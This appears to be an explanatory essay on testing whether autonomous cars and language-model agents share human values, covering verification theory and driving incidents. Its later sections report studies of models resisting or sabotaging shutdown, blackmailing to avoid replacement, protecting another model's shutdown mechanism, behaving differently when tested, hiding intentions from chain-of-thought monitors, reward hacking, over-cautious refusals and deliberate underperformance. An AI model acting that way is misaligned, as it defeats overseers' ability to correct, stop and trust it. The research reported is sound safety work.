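The weakest evidence concerns Tesla's driverless Robotaxis. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that NHTSA is considering a petition based on three videos from social media. The agency counts four incidents and no crashes, and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. A video can show that a car was speeding in an active school zone, but the logs are needed to tell whether its software had recognized the zone.

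### Which drivers should a car resemble?

Even if investigators knew exactly how each of these cars weighed safety against time, they would still need a human standard to compare it with. Five human drivers also passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January, four of them while the Waymo was stopped. If value alignment meant doing what most drivers on that street did, passing the bus illegally would count as aligned behavior.

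Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its lights flashing, and to stay stopped, without weighing the delay against the risk. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided on a recall, so the company evidently did not regard human practice as a sufficient excuse. It does use human drivers as a standard for its overall record. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer claims that it has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that comparison is sound, it measures the combined result of millions of decisions, so a car can do better than people on average and still make a trade-off at school buses that hardly anybody would defend.

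The law leaves many trade-offs open. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo struck the child, who had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation and noted that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A speed limit sets a maximum, but how much slower the car should go with children around is a matter of judgement, and a parent at the school gate may judge it differently from a passenger who is late for work.

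At the invented crosswalk, going fast is the better option only if w, the seconds of delay that a collision counts as, is below 444. Suppose the passenger would set w at 200 and the pedestrian would set it at 2000. The simple average is 1100, so the car should slow down. It should go fast only if the passenger's view gets more than about 86% of the weight in the average.

| Passenger's share | Pedestrian's share | Combined w | Better option |
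|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1100 | Slow |
| 86% | 14% | 452 | Slow |
| 87% | 13% | 434 | Fast |

A shift of one percentage point reverses the decision, even though the road and the car are unchanged and neither person has changed their mind.

### Scoring a manoeuvre by different people's reasons

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, found the same kind of switch in a simulation adapted from a real drive. In that drive, Tesla's software stayed behind a cyclist because the road markings prohibited overtaking, while a human driver overtook illegally. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car can stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap.

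Three people judge each option. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver wants to avoid delay, and a cyclist wants enough space and doesn't want a car close behind for long. Each person's satisfaction is a number between 0 and 1 at every moment, averaged over the manoeuvre. The total is

score = B × (a × policymaker's score + b × driver's score + c × cyclist's score)

Here a, b and c are the three people's shares of influence, which add up to 1. The factor B is meant to protect people from being ignored. It equals 1 when the shares are equal and falls to 0 if anyone's share is zero.

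When Suryana and colleagues gave the driver, cyclist and policymaker equal influence, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest. Strong influence for the driver also favoured the smallest gap, but the preferred option changed to the large gap when the cyclist had more influence and to staying behind when the policymaker had more. Near the boundaries between these outcomes, a minor change in influence was enough to switch the preferred option.

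The formula's details matter as much as the shares. A car one metre over the line still gets a compliance score of 0.82 at that moment, while waiting ten seconds beyond the driver's patience cuts the driver's score to 0.14, so it isn't surprising that illegal overtaking scores highest. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer may regard compliance as all or nothing, and say that they don't intend the framework as an endorsement of breaking the law. The framework also doesn't determine what the shares should be.

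The protective factor B depends only on the shares, so for any given shares it multiplies all four scores by the same number and can't change which option wins. If anyone's share is zero, all the scores become zero and can't be used to choose between the options. B also doesn't prevent a cyclist whose share is 1% from having almost no effect on the choice.

Suryana and colleagues suggest also using the framework in reverse, to infer which shares could have led to an observed manoeuvre. This gives a range of shares, just as a single fast passage gives only limits on w. A tester shouldn't infer a large difference in priorities from one difference in behaviour, because two cars with nearly identical priorities can make opposite choices if those priorities fall on either side of a boundary. The switch is sharp partly because the simulation offers only four options. A car that could choose any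 gap might adjust more gradually.

### Writing the priorities down beforehand

Another proposal is to agree on a car's priorities before it drives and to limit where they apply. Manufacturers already specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions, such as road type and weather, in which an automated car is considered safe to operate. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose adding a ranking of goals to create a *value-aligned operational design domain*. This states which goals the car may sacrifice for which others, under what conditions, and when the car must hand the decision to somebody else.

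In one example, a car on a highway may balance travel time, emissions and smooth traffic flow as it judges best. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer. If the car is at least 85% confident that it will exceed this limit, it has to ask the driver what to do. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands over control. The ranking of these goals can differ from trip to trip. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) notes that a passenger may care more about punctuality than saving energy on the way to an important meeting, but may have the opposite preference on a leisure trip.

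A published ranking of the car's priorities would give an observer something to check its behaviour against, as would the target that Großmann wants fixed beforehand. A formal test of alignment also needs such a standard. Waymo's school-bus fix is in effect one entry in such a ranking, since it puts staying stopped for the bus above clearing the road.

Rakow and colleagues have not tested their conceptual proposal on a vehicle. The January incident in Austin shows one difficulty. The car did roughly what they recommend by asking a person about a situation it was unsure of, but the person gave the wrong answer. A ranking that applies to "a school bus with active signals" cannot help if neither the car nor the person advising it recognises one.

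Rakow and colleagues also leave open how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. They suggest rules such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled. That could work for emissions, which add up over a journey, but a car that stayed stopped for only just over half of the school buses it met would fail. In such cases the car has to follow the ranking of values every time, and a tester needs to look for the rare situations in which it doesn't.

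## Designing a test of shared values

A learner driver spends less than an hour with an examiner and may then drive for decades. The examiner sees only a few crosswalks, but assumes that someone who slows down at those will slow down at others for the same reason. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) study whether a similarly short "driver's test" could check that an AI agent shares a person's values. The tester only needs to know whether the agent's reward function leads to choices the human would accept, which takes much less evidence than working out the whole function.

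They call an agent aligned within a margin ε if

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every situation s

Under the human's reward function, V*(s) is the most value any policy could obtain from situation s onwards, and V(s) is the value the agent's policy obtains. If ε is zero, the agent is exactly aligned.

At the invented crosswalk, a pedestrian who sets w at 2000 values a slow passage at −14 and a fast one at −28. A car that goes fast passes the test only if the tester tolerates a loss equivalent to 14 seconds of delay. At another crosswalk, where going fast saves 17 seconds for the same extra risk, the pedestrian still prefers the slow passage, but only by the equivalent of 1 second. A car that goes fast there is aligned with the pedestrian within a margin of 1, at least for that single choice.

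This standard is strict because it applies in every situation. A car that drives perfectly except in front of school buses fails if its loss there exceeds ε, no matter how good its average record is. V also includes everything that happens later, so small losses at many crosswalks can add up to a failure.

The definition is only about behaviour, so a car that slows down to protect its suspension is aligned if it always drives as the human would want. The agent's aims matter once the tester wants to judge its behaviour in situations nobody has observed. To make that judgement, Brown and colleagues assume the agent is rational, meaning it chooses whatever maximises its own reward function.

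This assumption greatly reduces the number of ways the car could behave. Suppose a town has 1,000 crosswalks, each with a different trade-off between time and risk. The car could go fast or slow down at each one, which gives 2^1000 possible patterns. But if it always maximises the same weighted sum of seconds and risk, and dislikes both, then each crosswalk has a threshold, like the 444 seconds at the original one, and the car slows down wherever the threshold is below its w. Only 1,001 patterns are then possible. Under the assumption, a single answer can therefore settle what the car will do at hundreds of crosswalks instead of only one.

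### From values to test questions

To see how the questions arise, give delay and collision risk a weight each:

utility = −θ₁ × (seconds) − θ₂ × (collision risk)

Here w is θ₂/θ₁. Passing slowly is at least as good as passing fast if 4θ₁ ≤ 0.009θ₂. The slow policy is optimal under every reward function that satisfies this condition, and these functions form its *consistent set*.

Belonging to that set isn't enough to pass, because the set includes the reward function that gives zero to everything. A car with that reward function may slow down today and speed tomorrow, since both earn it the same reward. Brown and colleagues therefore define a stricter *aligned set*, which contains only reward functions whose optimal policies are all optimal for the human too. At this crosswalk, the condition becomes 4θ₁ < 0.009θ₂, which the zero function fails because both sides equal 0.

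| Car | θ₁ | θ₂ | In the consistent set | In the aligned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 2000 | Yes | Yes |
| Hasty | 1 | 200 | No | No |
| Has no preferences | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Exactly at the threshold | 0.009 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Likes delay, ignores collisions | −1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The last car belongs in the aligned set because it would slow down at this crosswalk every time. It would also drive too slowly on an empty road, but the definition covers only the environment the tester has specified.

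A larger environment produces one such inequality for each action the human would reject in each situation. For each action, the tester adds up how much of each feature the agent can expect from then on, and requires that the agent's weights favour the acceptable action. Many of these inequalities are redundant. Suppose that going fast saves 1, 2.5, 4 or 20 seconds at four crosswalks, always for the same extra risk. The pedestrian with w = 2000 wants the car to slow down at the first three and go fast at the fourth. For a car whose weights penalise delay, w must then be above 111, above 278, above 444 and below 2,222. Any w above 444 is also above 111 and 278, so the tester needs only two questions, about the third and fourth crosswalks. With more features, linear programming, a standard method, can find the redundant inequalities.

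If the human only wants the car to slow down at the original crosswalk, one question is enough. The tester describes a 12-second passage with a collision risk of 0.001 and an 8-second passage with a risk of 0.01, then asks which the car prefers. The careful car prefers the slower passage, while the hasty car prefers the faster one and fails the test.

### Questions that can settle the matter

Brown and colleagues show that several kinds of question allow exact verification, provided that the agent is rational and its reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's. The simplest method is to ask the agent for its weights and check whether they satisfy the inequalities. The tester can also ask how much reward the agent gets in particular situations and calculate the weights from the answers. With two features, two suitably different situations are enough.

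Asking for long-term values also works. If the car reports a value of −14 for the slow passage and −28 for the fast one, the required inequality holds. Finally, the tester can ask which of two trajectories the agent prefers, as in the crosswalk question. Each answer checks one inequality without revealing any of the numbers.

Watching what the agent does is less informative than asking what it prefers. A car that slows down shows only that slowing was at least as good for it as going fast, which is the condition for the consistent set. An indifferent car also meets that condition, and it could slow down at every crosswalk in the test, then speed at the next one without violating the assumption of rationality.

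A tester who watched the car in every situation would know whether it met the definition, since the definition concerns only behaviour. But that test would no longer be short, because even the simulated 60-metre road with the parked truck had about 120,000 states. For testers who can see only actions, Brown and colleagues propose heuristics, such as choosing situations where a wrong action would be very bad for the human. These heuristics can make a test more informative but can't guarantee the result.

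If a car runs on one large neural network, the tester may only be able to watch it drive. Such a car has no file of weights to read out and may be unable to compare two described passages. Examining the network mathematically is also hard. Großmann cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

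### How well the tests worked

Brown and colleagues tried their exact and approximate tests in a wide range of gridworlds, where a simulated agent moves from square to square, and in a driving simulation with continuous movement. They considered humans who could state a reward function and humans whose values were only implicit.

A human who can't name a value for w may still know which of two passages is better. Suppose a pedestrian wants the car to slow down when going fast would save 4 seconds, but wants it to go fast when that would save 20. The tester can ask the car the same two questions. If the answers match, both have a w between 444 and 2,222, but they can still disagree within that range. With a saving of 10 seconds, a pedestrian with w = 2,200 wants the car to slow down, while a car with w = 500 goes fast and loses 9.8 by the pedestrian's standard. More questions would narrow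 the range, so the tester has to decide how large a loss is acceptable.

Another team later re-implemented the gridworld tests, drawing partly on the original code. *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* reports high accuracy with few questions, and low rates of both false passes and false failures. The tests also worked when the team gave the agents more actions and made the reward a non-linear function of the features.

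The reproduction makes it less likely that the original calculations contain a mistake. It provides little evidence about real cars, because the tests used simulated agents of the kind the theory was written for, and researchers can look up those agents' reward functions.

### Testing in more than one environment

The car that likes delay shows why a pass in one environment may mean little in another. At the crosswalk, slow passages are always safer, so liking delay and disliking collisions lead to the same choice. If there is a footbridge and nobody crosses the road, the human wants the car to drive on, but the car that likes delay still has a reason to slow down.

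No number of questions can solve this problem if they all concern one environment that is too uniform. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* for agents whose reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose no cyclist ever comes near a particular crosswalk. Nothing the car does there affects cyclists, so the weight it gives them cancels out of every comparison. A car that gives weight to cyclists and one that doesn't will give identical answers to every question about this crosswalk. The general proof changes the correct weights in a direction that affects no comparison in the first environment, but by enough to reverse a comparison in a second environment.

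One environment can be more useful than another. In one of the paper's examples, two small grids contain the same two kinds of square in different layouts. An agent that learned its reward from unlimited feedback in the first grid would also behave correctly in the second, but not the other way round. A tester who could use only one grid should choose the first.

More encouragingly, Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can design environments freely can use just two to check a rational agent's alignment across infinitely many others. The other environments may have different actions and consequences, but they must have the same states, and the human must value those states in the same way.

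The crosswalk example shows why a test can need so few environments. Suppose the human's w is 2,000 and the tester wants the car's to be within 200 of it. The tester builds one crosswalk where going fast saves 16.2 seconds for the usual extra risk of 0.009, and another where it saves 19.8 seconds for the same extra risk. The car's choice should switch at a w of 1,800 at the first crosswalk and 2,200 at the second. If a car that dislikes delay slows down at the first and goes fast at the second, its w is between those values. It may still disagree with the human at another crosswalk, but if the extra risk there is the same, the loss can't exceed 1.8 seconds. Amin and Singh needed a longer series of environments because they were searching for an unknown value, while this tester already knows the right value and only has to check on either side of it.

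The same idea extends to many outcomes. Suppose the human's reward function is scaled so that the best state scores 1, the worst scores 0, and a late but safe arrival scores 0.99. In the first environment, the agent can keep the late arrival permanently or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability 0.995 and to the worst otherwise. In the second, the probability of the best state is 0.985. An agent that values late arrival as the human does takes the first gamble and refuses the second. The test includes a separate pair of gambles for every other state between the best and the worst.

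The test uses two environments but involves more than two decisions, because the tester has to learn what the agent would do in every state of both. The tester also has to control what each action leads to. The agent must understand these artificial consequences and have some preferences, because an indifferent agent could pass by luck. Nobody could run such a test on a real road, because the tester would have to give the car a real opportunity to hit someone.

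### Choosing the environments

Larian and colleagues consider the more realistic case of choosing from a fixed set of environments. They study teaching, where an agent learns a reward function from a teacher's answers, and describe testing as the complementary problem. Testing relies on the same inequalities, but the tester compares the agent's answers with the correct ones instead of supplying answers.

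The HSCOT algorithm first lists all the inequalities that feedback in the available environments could establish. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most inequalities not yet covered. Finally, it chooses feedback within the selected environments in the same way.

The researchers tested HSCOT on two sets of 50 simulated environments. One set consisted of grids of 36 squares. In the other, the agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. The weights there were −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step. Ten environments in each set were not used for teaching. In these ten, agents taught by HSCOT did as well as the best possible policy in the plain grids and almost as well in the lava grids. Agents that received the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse in both.

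When the teacher gave demonstrations, HSCOT succeeded with fewer environments than random selection, averaging 4.3 plain grids and 5.5 lava grids against 5.2 and 7.1. It also covered every inequality on its list, but the researchers designed it to do that, so the performance in unfamiliar environments is better evidence that the selection helped.

The most informative type of feedback also depended on how much feedback there was. With only five pieces, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most, because a single demonstration implies that the chosen route is better than many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between pairs of trajectories narrowed it down most, because they can establish how the other routes rank, while demonstrations show only which route is best.

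However, a tester who asks about random pairs may learn very little. In the lava grids, random comparisons worked less well than stopping the agent in the middle of a run, because the two routes seldom differed in whether they touched lava. The simulated stops tended to come just before the agent entered the lava. Similarly, a tester could ask a hundred questions about drives in which nobody comes near the car and learn nothing about how it treats pedestrians.

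Larian and colleagues assume a teacher who knows the correct reward function and never makes a mistake. They leave noisy human feedback and continuous environments, such as real roads, to future work.

### When the assumptions fail

The careful car with β = 0.2 has the same values as the pedestrian (w = 2000), but it still goes fast with probability 0.057 and so loses the equivalent of 0.8 seconds on an average passage. It therefore isn't exactly aligned by the definition. A tester can allow for this with a suitable margin.

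Mistaken beliefs are more dangerous. The careful car misled by the parked van would correctly answer that it prefers 12 seconds with a risk of 0.001 to 8 seconds with a risk of 0.01. It would still pass the van fast, because it wrongly believes that the risks are ten times lower. The question supplies the true risks, so the answer shows only how the car weighs them. The definition requires good behaviour, which also depends on adequate perception and planning, so the tester has to check those separately.

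The test can also fail if the car cares about something the tester left out. Suppose the hasty car (w = 200) dislikes hitting a speed bump fast as much as it dislikes 5 seconds of delay. At a crosswalk with a bump, the fast passage is worth −15 to it and the slow one −12.2, so it slows down. Without the bump, the fast passage is worth −10 and the car speeds. If every test crosswalk has a bump, the car passes because of the bumps, which the tester's two features, seconds and risk, can't represent. An agent with a misgeneralised goal could pass a test in this way even if all the calculations were correct. A question that specifies only seconds and risk would expose this particular car, provided the car takes the question literally and doesn't imagine a bump.

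Agents can also give wrong answers without any intention to deceive. For example, the CoinRun agent's critic rated the spot just before the wall highest, although the agent ran through the wall. A tester who took long-term values from the critic would have had an answer that didn't match the agent's choices. Before relying on reported values or preferences, the tester should compare some of them with what the agent does.

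Even a perfect agent can fail the test if the human's answers are wrong. Suppose the pedestrian has a w of 2000 and is as noisy as the careful car, and so gives the wrong answer to 5.7% of questions like the one at the crosswalk. An answer key of 20 such questions has about a 69% chance of containing at least one mistake. Asking the pedestrian each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces this to about 17%, if the mistakes are independent. A precise test needs questions close to the pedestrian's threshold, which would produce more mistakes. The tester must also decide beforehand whether the key should contain the passenger's values or the pedestrian's.

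### Agents that recognise a test

All these tests assume that the agent uses the same reward function during the test and afterwards. An agent is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on signs that someone is testing it. For example, a car might slow down whenever it detects the markings of a test track. In the terms of the driver's test, being tested is then a feature that affects the car's choices but doesn't appear in the human's reward function.

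If 95 cars in 100 are careful and the other 5 are hasty but slow down during tests, all 100 pass. Of the cars that passed, 5% are still hasty, and a longer test of the same kind won't change that. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) generalises this argument. If there can be agents that can tell when they are being tested, passing a finite test of behaviour shows only that an agent complies under those test conditions. It may behave quite differently elsewhere.

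The dependence needn't be deliberate. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes an agent that has overfitted to quirks of the test from one that changes its behaviour to pursue different aims in different settings. Nobody can tell the two apart within the test. To show that such behaviour is possible, he fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when explicit signals indicated an evaluation and behave differently when they were absent. Because he trained the model to do this, we can't use it to estimate how often such behaviour arises by itself.

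There is some evidence that a model's awareness of tests can increase without anyone training for it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, reports that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental, capabilities-focused training run at OpenAI.

Removing obvious signs of a test helps only if the tester finds every sign the agent uses. Santos-Grueiro argues that verification therefore needs information beyond inputs and outputs, such as evidence from inside the system. Monitoring after release is another partial remedy. Großmann describes guardrails that inspect an AI system's inputs, outputs and actions during use. Such a monitor could compare the car's speed at ordinary crosswalks with its speed on the test track. A large difference would show that the test result doesn't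 apply to ordinary driving, though the cause might be heavier traffic rather than awareness of the test.

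## Inferring the motives of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, including *tool calls*, which are commands that other software carries out, such as opening a file or running a program. The agent's trajectory is a transcript that an investigator can read line by line. Investigators can also rerun the agent a thousand times with one sentence of its instructions altered, which nobody can do with a car and a real pedestrian. But altering a sentence can change more than the investigator meant it to, as it did in one of Ward and colleagues' trials with GPT-4. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, though the reasons they give may not be the real ones.

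### Recovering a reward from a model's answers

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. If people often prefer long answers because those contain more facts, the second model may give high scores for length itself, and the language model may learn to pad its answers. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring this way is called *reward hacking*.

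Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt to recover a language model's objective from its answers by inverse reinforcement learning. They chose the objective themselves so that they could check the result. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier's scores as the reward. They then paired non-toxic answers from each trained model with toxic answers it had given to the same prompts before this training. Their algorithm looked for a reward function that scored the non-toxic answer in each pair higher.

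The recovered functions correctly classified texts as toxic or non-toxic 84% of the time for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. New models trained on them did at least as well on toxicity benchmarks as models trained on the real reward. But the recovered functions were slightly more accurate than the classifier that supplied the real reward. This is a reason for caution, because a faithful copy would have made the same mistakes as the classifier. The researchers had also sorted the answers into toxic and non-toxic beforehand, so the algorithm could have learned to recognise toxicity from the sorting, regardless of what the trained model was aiming at.

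The method of Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, doesn't need this sorting. It compares a model's answers before and after RLHF. It assumes that the trained model is noisily rational, except that answers the earlier model favoured keep a head start. Apart from the choice of units, the reward is then

reward of an answer = log(probability after training / probability before training) + a constant for each prompt

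Suppose a model gave a long answer to some question 20% of the time before training and 60% of the time after, and otherwise gave a short one. The long answer has become three times as likely and the short one half as likely, so the long answer's reward is higher by log 3 − log 0.5, or about 1.79. An observer who saw only the trained model, and assumed that it gave both answers equally often before training, would estimate the difference at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

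The formula recovers only what the training rewarded. If the model already flattered people before RLHF and the training didn't change that habit, the two probabilities are equal, so the formula assigns flattery a value of zero.

Calculating the constant would require a sum over every possible answer, so the researchers instead train a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set in which all the others come from the earlier model. The score that the network learns to give each answer serves as the reward. They then break this score down into features that each add or subtract points. In known examples of reward hacking, they flag the features that contribute at least two standard deviations more points than average.

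Beigi and colleagues tested this on an artificially flawed reward, on padded answers and on excessively cautious refusals. The recovered rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. New models trained on the recovered rewards gave answers that won about half of their comparisons with the original models' answers. More than 90% of the answers that the flagged features identified as reward hacking were correctly identified.

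Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several reward functions can produce the same behaviour, and they claim only to explain how training changed the model. Their formula leaves less ambiguity than the one Cao and colleagues derived, because it treats a whole answer as a single action with no later consequences. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot's reply, but the ambiguity returns when an agent issues hundreds of commands that build on one another. The method also needs examples of the fault it is meant to detect, so it could miss a fault that nobody has noticed.

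### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI systems, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. In its experiment, models solving a series of simple maths problems received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently interfered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on, sometimes even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

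Palisade's fuller paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with shutdown. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Stricter wording mostly reduced the interference, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

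One explanation is that these models want to survive. Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for a simpler one in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The models had instructions to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, but it wasn't clear which instruction took priority. The team ran its own version of the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes in each condition.

| Condition | Gemini complied at once |
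|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team also tried the last three conditions on o3 and o4-mini, and both complied every time in 500 episodes.

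The 7% in the first row is the share of episodes in which Gemini complied with the shutdown immediately. The team counted anything else as a failure, including submitting the answers early or saving them, so the other 93% of episodes weren't necessarily sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so Gemini's 93% isn't comparable with Grok 4's figure.

The last row is the most informative under Ward and colleagues' definition. Gemini stopped resisting shutdown once it had finished the task, so it had been resisting in order to finish. A model that valued staying on for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist. Gemini did intend to stay on in the first condition, but only as a means of finishing the task, like the robot that resists shutdown until it has fetched the coffee.

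The results with clearer instructions are weaker evidence about motive. They show that following instructions mattered more to Gemini than staying on, but they don't rule out a mild preference for staying on. The DeepMind team accepts this possibility and concludes that the environment is too ambiguous to measure such a preference. Zero failures in 1,000 episodes is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

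Gemini may also have been confused about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Its written reasoning raised this question in 33% of the episodes where it had no advance instruction and failed to comply, and in 89% of the smaller number where it had one and still failed. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking a key will end the game may assume that the real puzzle is how to take it anyway.

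Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which did not eliminate the interference. When the DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording in DeepMind's environment, it also found that wording less effective than DeepMind's. According to Live Science, Palisade thinks that survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions can't be the whole explanation. But the two groups disagree less than it might seem, because Palisade also describes the models in its paper as interfering in order to complete their task.

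People disagree about how worrying that motive is. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that a model which works out that it must stay on to finish a maths quiz is already reasoning in the way safety researchers fear. Staying on helps with almost any task, and developers can't write an exception for every harmful step that might be useful. One of the researchers replied that a goal that comes from the user's instructions is much easier to control than one the model carries from task to task, because the user can add constraints that take priority. The commenter answered that a model could rediscover the usefulness of staying on in every new task, with much the same result. The main question is whether models will reliably obey such constraints in situations their developers did not foresee.

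In an experiment by Anthropic, most models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid replacement, even though they had no explicit goal. Anthropic could not determine how much of this behavior came from a desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up.

Later results are also mixed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers found almost no sabotage for self-preservation once they removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal. Businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left it out, but they found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of positive interactions. Pressure to complete a task can't easily explain this result.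 Gemini may have valued the other model or taken the friendly history as a hint about what to do.

### A score for functional intentionality

Regulators may want to know how strongly a system pursues goals before anyone asks what a particular goal was. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test for this. Evaluators give the system 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

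- **Purpose:** it works towards a stable objective.
- **Foresight:** it anticipates consequences.
- **Volition:** it starts actions that nobody prompted.
- **Temporal commitment:** it keeps to a plan despite interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its steps fit its aims and its explanations.

The average corresponds to one of five levels, from 0 to 4. Level 3 begins at an average of 3.0, and level 4 at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision would score about 3.0. They suggest that, at that level, a lawyer should have to approve its key clauses.

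The score measures how organised a system is in pursuing its goals but doesn't identify those goals. A model that keeps solving maths problems after a shutdown notice would presumably score high on commitment whether its goal was to finish the problems or to avoid being shut down. A careful car and a car whose goal is to cause collisions could also get the same score if they planned equally well.

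The average can hide important differences too. A system that scores 4 on every dimension except foresight, where it scores 0, averages 3.2 and reaches the same level as one that scores about 3 on every dimension. Chiappetta and Mahari therefore recommend safeguards for particular dimensions. They describe the test as a proposal that nobody has yet validated, and warn that a system might behave differently when it is being evaluated.

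### Whether written reasons are the real ones

Researchers call a model's written reasoning its *chain of thought*. They can test whether it mentions what influenced an answer by asking the same question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had an effect, and researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments of this kind with multiple-choice questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the reasoning mentioned them in only 20 to 30% of cases.

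An investigator can't rule out an influence just because a model's reasoning doesn't mention it. Suppose a hint determines 40% of a model's answers, and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the hint determined the answer falls only from 40% to 33%.

A model can leave an influence out of its written reasoning without aiming to hide it, though some researchers interpret such omissions as attempts to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether written reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answers at all. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, for example, a model worked out the right answer in writing and then chose a different one.

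Reading a model's reasoning can be useful even when the reasoning is incomplete. OpenAI compared ways of monitoring models in 13 evaluations across 24 environments and found that reading the reasoning was far more effective than reading only the outputs. But monitoring may make the reasoning less informative. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which developers monitored models' reasoning to prevent cheating, and the models seem to have learned to leave their intentions out of it.

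In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this source of evidence had weakened in its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". At most output lengths, Astra's reasoning was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

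People who read Astra's reasoning will have a harder time finding out what it is doing, but this doesn't establish that Astra conceals its motives. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that OpenAI planned to deploy Astra with additional monitoring of its chain of thought. That monitoring relies on reasoning that has become less informative.

### What the critics object to

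Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the research so far can't establish whether AI systems are *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals). They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Enthusiasm for this research faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange, with no grammatical structure, which an animal could have produced by signing almost at random until somebody fed it.

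Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to rely less on anecdotes, test ordinary explanations and include control conditions. One widely repeated anecdote is that GPT-4 hired a worker online and deceived him into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People who repeat it often omit that a researcher had suggested the website and used it on the model's behalf.

Researchers also distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. In one study, a model followed instructions to give wrong answers when the right ones might be dangerous. This shows that the model can underperform on purpose, but not that it would do so without the instructions.

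Like Shanahan, they object to mental language that the evidence doesn't support, such as the claim that models "understand that they are scheming". An audience learns little about an actor's own wishes from a convincing performance as a gangster.

Researchers who run such experiments accept much of this criticism, but they defend anecdotes for some purposes. A single case can disprove the claim that a model always follows its developer's rules. They also defend using words for mental states, because nobody can define deception without referring to what the deceiver believes. If a model is playing a character, the character's aims still matter to the people who deal with the model.

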